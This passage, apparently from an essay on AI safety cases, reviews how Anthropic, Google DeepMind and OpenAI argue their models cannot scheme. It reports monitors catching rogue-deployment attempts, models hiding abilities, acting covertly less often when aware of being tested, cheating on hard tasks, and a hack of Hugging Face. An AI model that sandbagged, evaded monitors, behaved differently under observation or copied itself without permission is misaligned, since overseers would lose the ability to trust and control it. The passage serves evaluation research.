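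The outside review of the August argument was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can find a gap in its argument, but to catch a model hiding its abilities they would need to find a transcript that Anthropic overlooked, which they can't do. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

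### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind made a similar argument from inability in 2025. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* presents five tests of stealth, which is a model's ability to reason about oversight and get around it. It also presents eleven tests of situational awareness, which is a model's ability to reason about itself, its surroundings and how people are using it. Phuong and colleagues argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming in real use. None of the leading models they tested showed concerning levels of either ability.

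This standard is clearer than Anthropic's because it names in advance the abilities a scheming model would need. But it is open to the same objection, since a model's failure is evidence that it lacks an ability only if the model was trying. The results are also too old to apply to the models of late 2026.

OpenAI's public work that year focused more on models' willingness to act covertly than on their ability to do so. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed sandbagging and undermining safeguards under research categories, separate from the tracked categories that had formal risk thresholds. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to reason about rules against covert action, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. This low rate doesn't show that the model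 is unable to act covertly. The researchers also found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested, so 0.4% may underestimate the rate in real use.

URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) summarises a more recent METR study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering February and March 2026. METR examined whether agents could start a rogue deployment (run copies of themselves without the company's permission). It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it very robust. Monitors caught more than 80% of attempts in artificial scenarios. On a test of subversion, models scored about 72%, compared with about 90% for human experts.

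SHADE-Arena had no human results when Anthropic relied on it in February, which is why that last comparison is useful. It makes the models look closer to expert saboteurs than Anthropic's wording suggests, though a score on one test doesn't show how well either would do against a real company.

METR's study also analysed 44 incidents of misalignment, and found that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. Mowshowitz describes failures at OpenAI that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He considers most of the damage incidental, including some corruption of OpenAI's training process. A model can do that sort of harm without meaning to hide anything, so it could happen even if Anthropic is right that its models lack strong covert capabilities.
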